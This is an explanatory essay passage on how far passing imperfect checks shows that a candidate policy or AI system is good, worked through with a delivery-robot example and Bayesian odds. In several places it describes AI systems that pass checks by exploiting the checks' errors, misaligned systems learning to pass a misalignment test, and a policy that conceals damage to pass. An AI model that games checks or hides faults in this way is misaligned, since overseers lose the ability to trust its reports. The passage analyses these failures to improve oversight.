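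Razeghi also recommends testing responses that a model writes itself. If the operator only asks a language model to choose between two prepared replies to a customer, the test can't measure how often the model would have asked a question or refused instead.

### Finding the fault after a failed check

A failed check can also mislead. Suppose the robot takes the road if it is open and the cobbles if it is closed, and the owner allows at most 5% of boxes to break. In the environment model, the road is closed 60% of the time and the cobbles break one box in ten, so the calculated breakage rate is 6% and the policy fails.

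The policy may be at fault, since it could have waited for the road to reopen. But the closure rate may have been measured during a month of roadworks. If the usual rate is 20%, only 2% of boxes break. The formal constraint may also be wrong. If half the boxes it counts as broken are only scuffed, and the owner doesn't mind scuffs, the rate that matters is 3%.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem at the start of the twentieth century. A hypothesis makes predictions only together with other assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this holist underdetermination and gives two examples from astronomy. When Uranus didn't follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed another planet, which led to the discovery of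 Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from the prediction, they proposed a planet called Vulcan, but it didn't exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit.

W. V. O. Quine went further, arguing that people can keep any belief if they change enough of their other beliefs. This is tempting for an operator who has paid for a policy and would rather rewrite the constraint than train another policy. But Larry Laudan objected that such radical conclusions confuse a weak form of underdetermination with a much stronger one. Even when several assumptions could be at fault, some may be more likely than others to be wrong.

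The operator can usually test each possible source of the fault separately. Counting closures for a few weeks checks the environment model, and showing the owner some scuffed boxes checks the constraint. The operator can also run a policy that should pass, such as "always take the road". If it fails the same check, the fault probably isn't in the candidate. If it passes, the constraint can be met, but the closure rate could still be wrong. The Neptune explanation persuaded astronomers because they found the planet where the calculation placed it. Similarly, an operator who blames the roadworks should be able to find their start and end dates.

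Mistakes of this kind can also allow a bad policy to pass the filter. If the cobbles break 30% of boxes and the road is closed 20% of the time, the policy breaks 6% of its boxes, but a model with the old breakage rate gives 2%.

### Selecting a survivor with imperfect checks

How much a pass is worth also depends on the pool. Suppose 10% of the candidates are good and always pass. Another 85% are bad and pass each independent check with probability 0.2. The remaining 5% are bad in a way that none of these checks can detect, so they always pass. After k checks, the probability that a survivor is good is

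0.10 / (0.10 + 0.85 × 0.2ᵏ + 0.05)

| Checks passed | Candidates that survive | Survivors that are good | Bad survivors that always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% | 6% |
| 1 | 32% | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 18% | 54% | 60% |
| 3 | 16% | 64% | 88% |
| 5 | 15% | 67% | 99% |

The first three checks are very useful, but adding more checks like them can never raise the probability above 67%, because they remove none of the last 5% of candidates, which always pass. Repeating the same check on the same cases would leave it at 31%. The operator needs a different kind of check to raise the ceiling. If a probe caught half of that 5% and no good candidates, the ceiling would rise to 80%.

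These percentages are invented, and a real operator doesn't know them. The pool may contain no good candidate, particularly if all the candidates share an error. With twenty bad candidates in the same proportions, there is still a 73% chance that at least one passes three checks. The operator would then see the same clean record as with a good pool.

Adding checks can make a surviving candidate less likely to be good. Suppose good candidates pass each check only 95% of the time, perhaps because the checks contain a few mistakes, while the 5% of candidates that are bad but undetectable pass every time. The probability that a survivor is good then peaks at 61% after four checks and falls below 50% after 14. By that point, each further check removes good candidates and keeps bad ones that exploit its errors.

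What passing a check shows also depends on whether the operator uses the check to reject finished candidates or to train them. In an example from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 10% of AI systems are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals their developers intended, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of the others. If the developer discards failures and trains again until a system passes, that system has a 50% probability of being aligned. According to the post, training against the test instead would probably leave the probability near 10%, because a misaligned system can learn to pass with a small change. The post includes the caveat that rejecting failures achieves little when good systems are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a system that passes has only a 2% probability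 of being aligned.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a check can also increase the share of good candidates. It compares methods with Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds that a survivor is good = odds before the check × P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad)

If training on a check made half the robot's candidates good and all of them pass, the check would no longer separate good candidates from bad ones, but a candidate that passed would have a 50% chance of being good. That is higher than the 31% from one check kept out of training and lower than the 64% from three. Nobody can tell in advance whether the improvement in the candidates will outweigh the loss of the check, so the post is right to warn against a general rule.

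The formula also shows that a check lowers the share of good policies when bad policies pass more often than good ones. Suppose the operator passes policies that report few broken boxes. An honest policy that reports every scuff may pass 60% of the time, while one that conceals damage may pass 90% of the time. If 10% of the policies were honest before the check, only about 7% of those that pass are honest.

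The same post argues against treating repeated attempts as independent, because one person's training ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose the operator thinks a training method is equally likely to make 20% of candidates good or to make none good. A single candidate that passes three checks is good with probability 64%, as in the table. But if nine others from the same method have failed, the probability is only 28%, since the failures suggest that the method doesn't work. The operator should record every failed candidate and how it was trained, and consider a new method before training an eleventh candidate in the same way.
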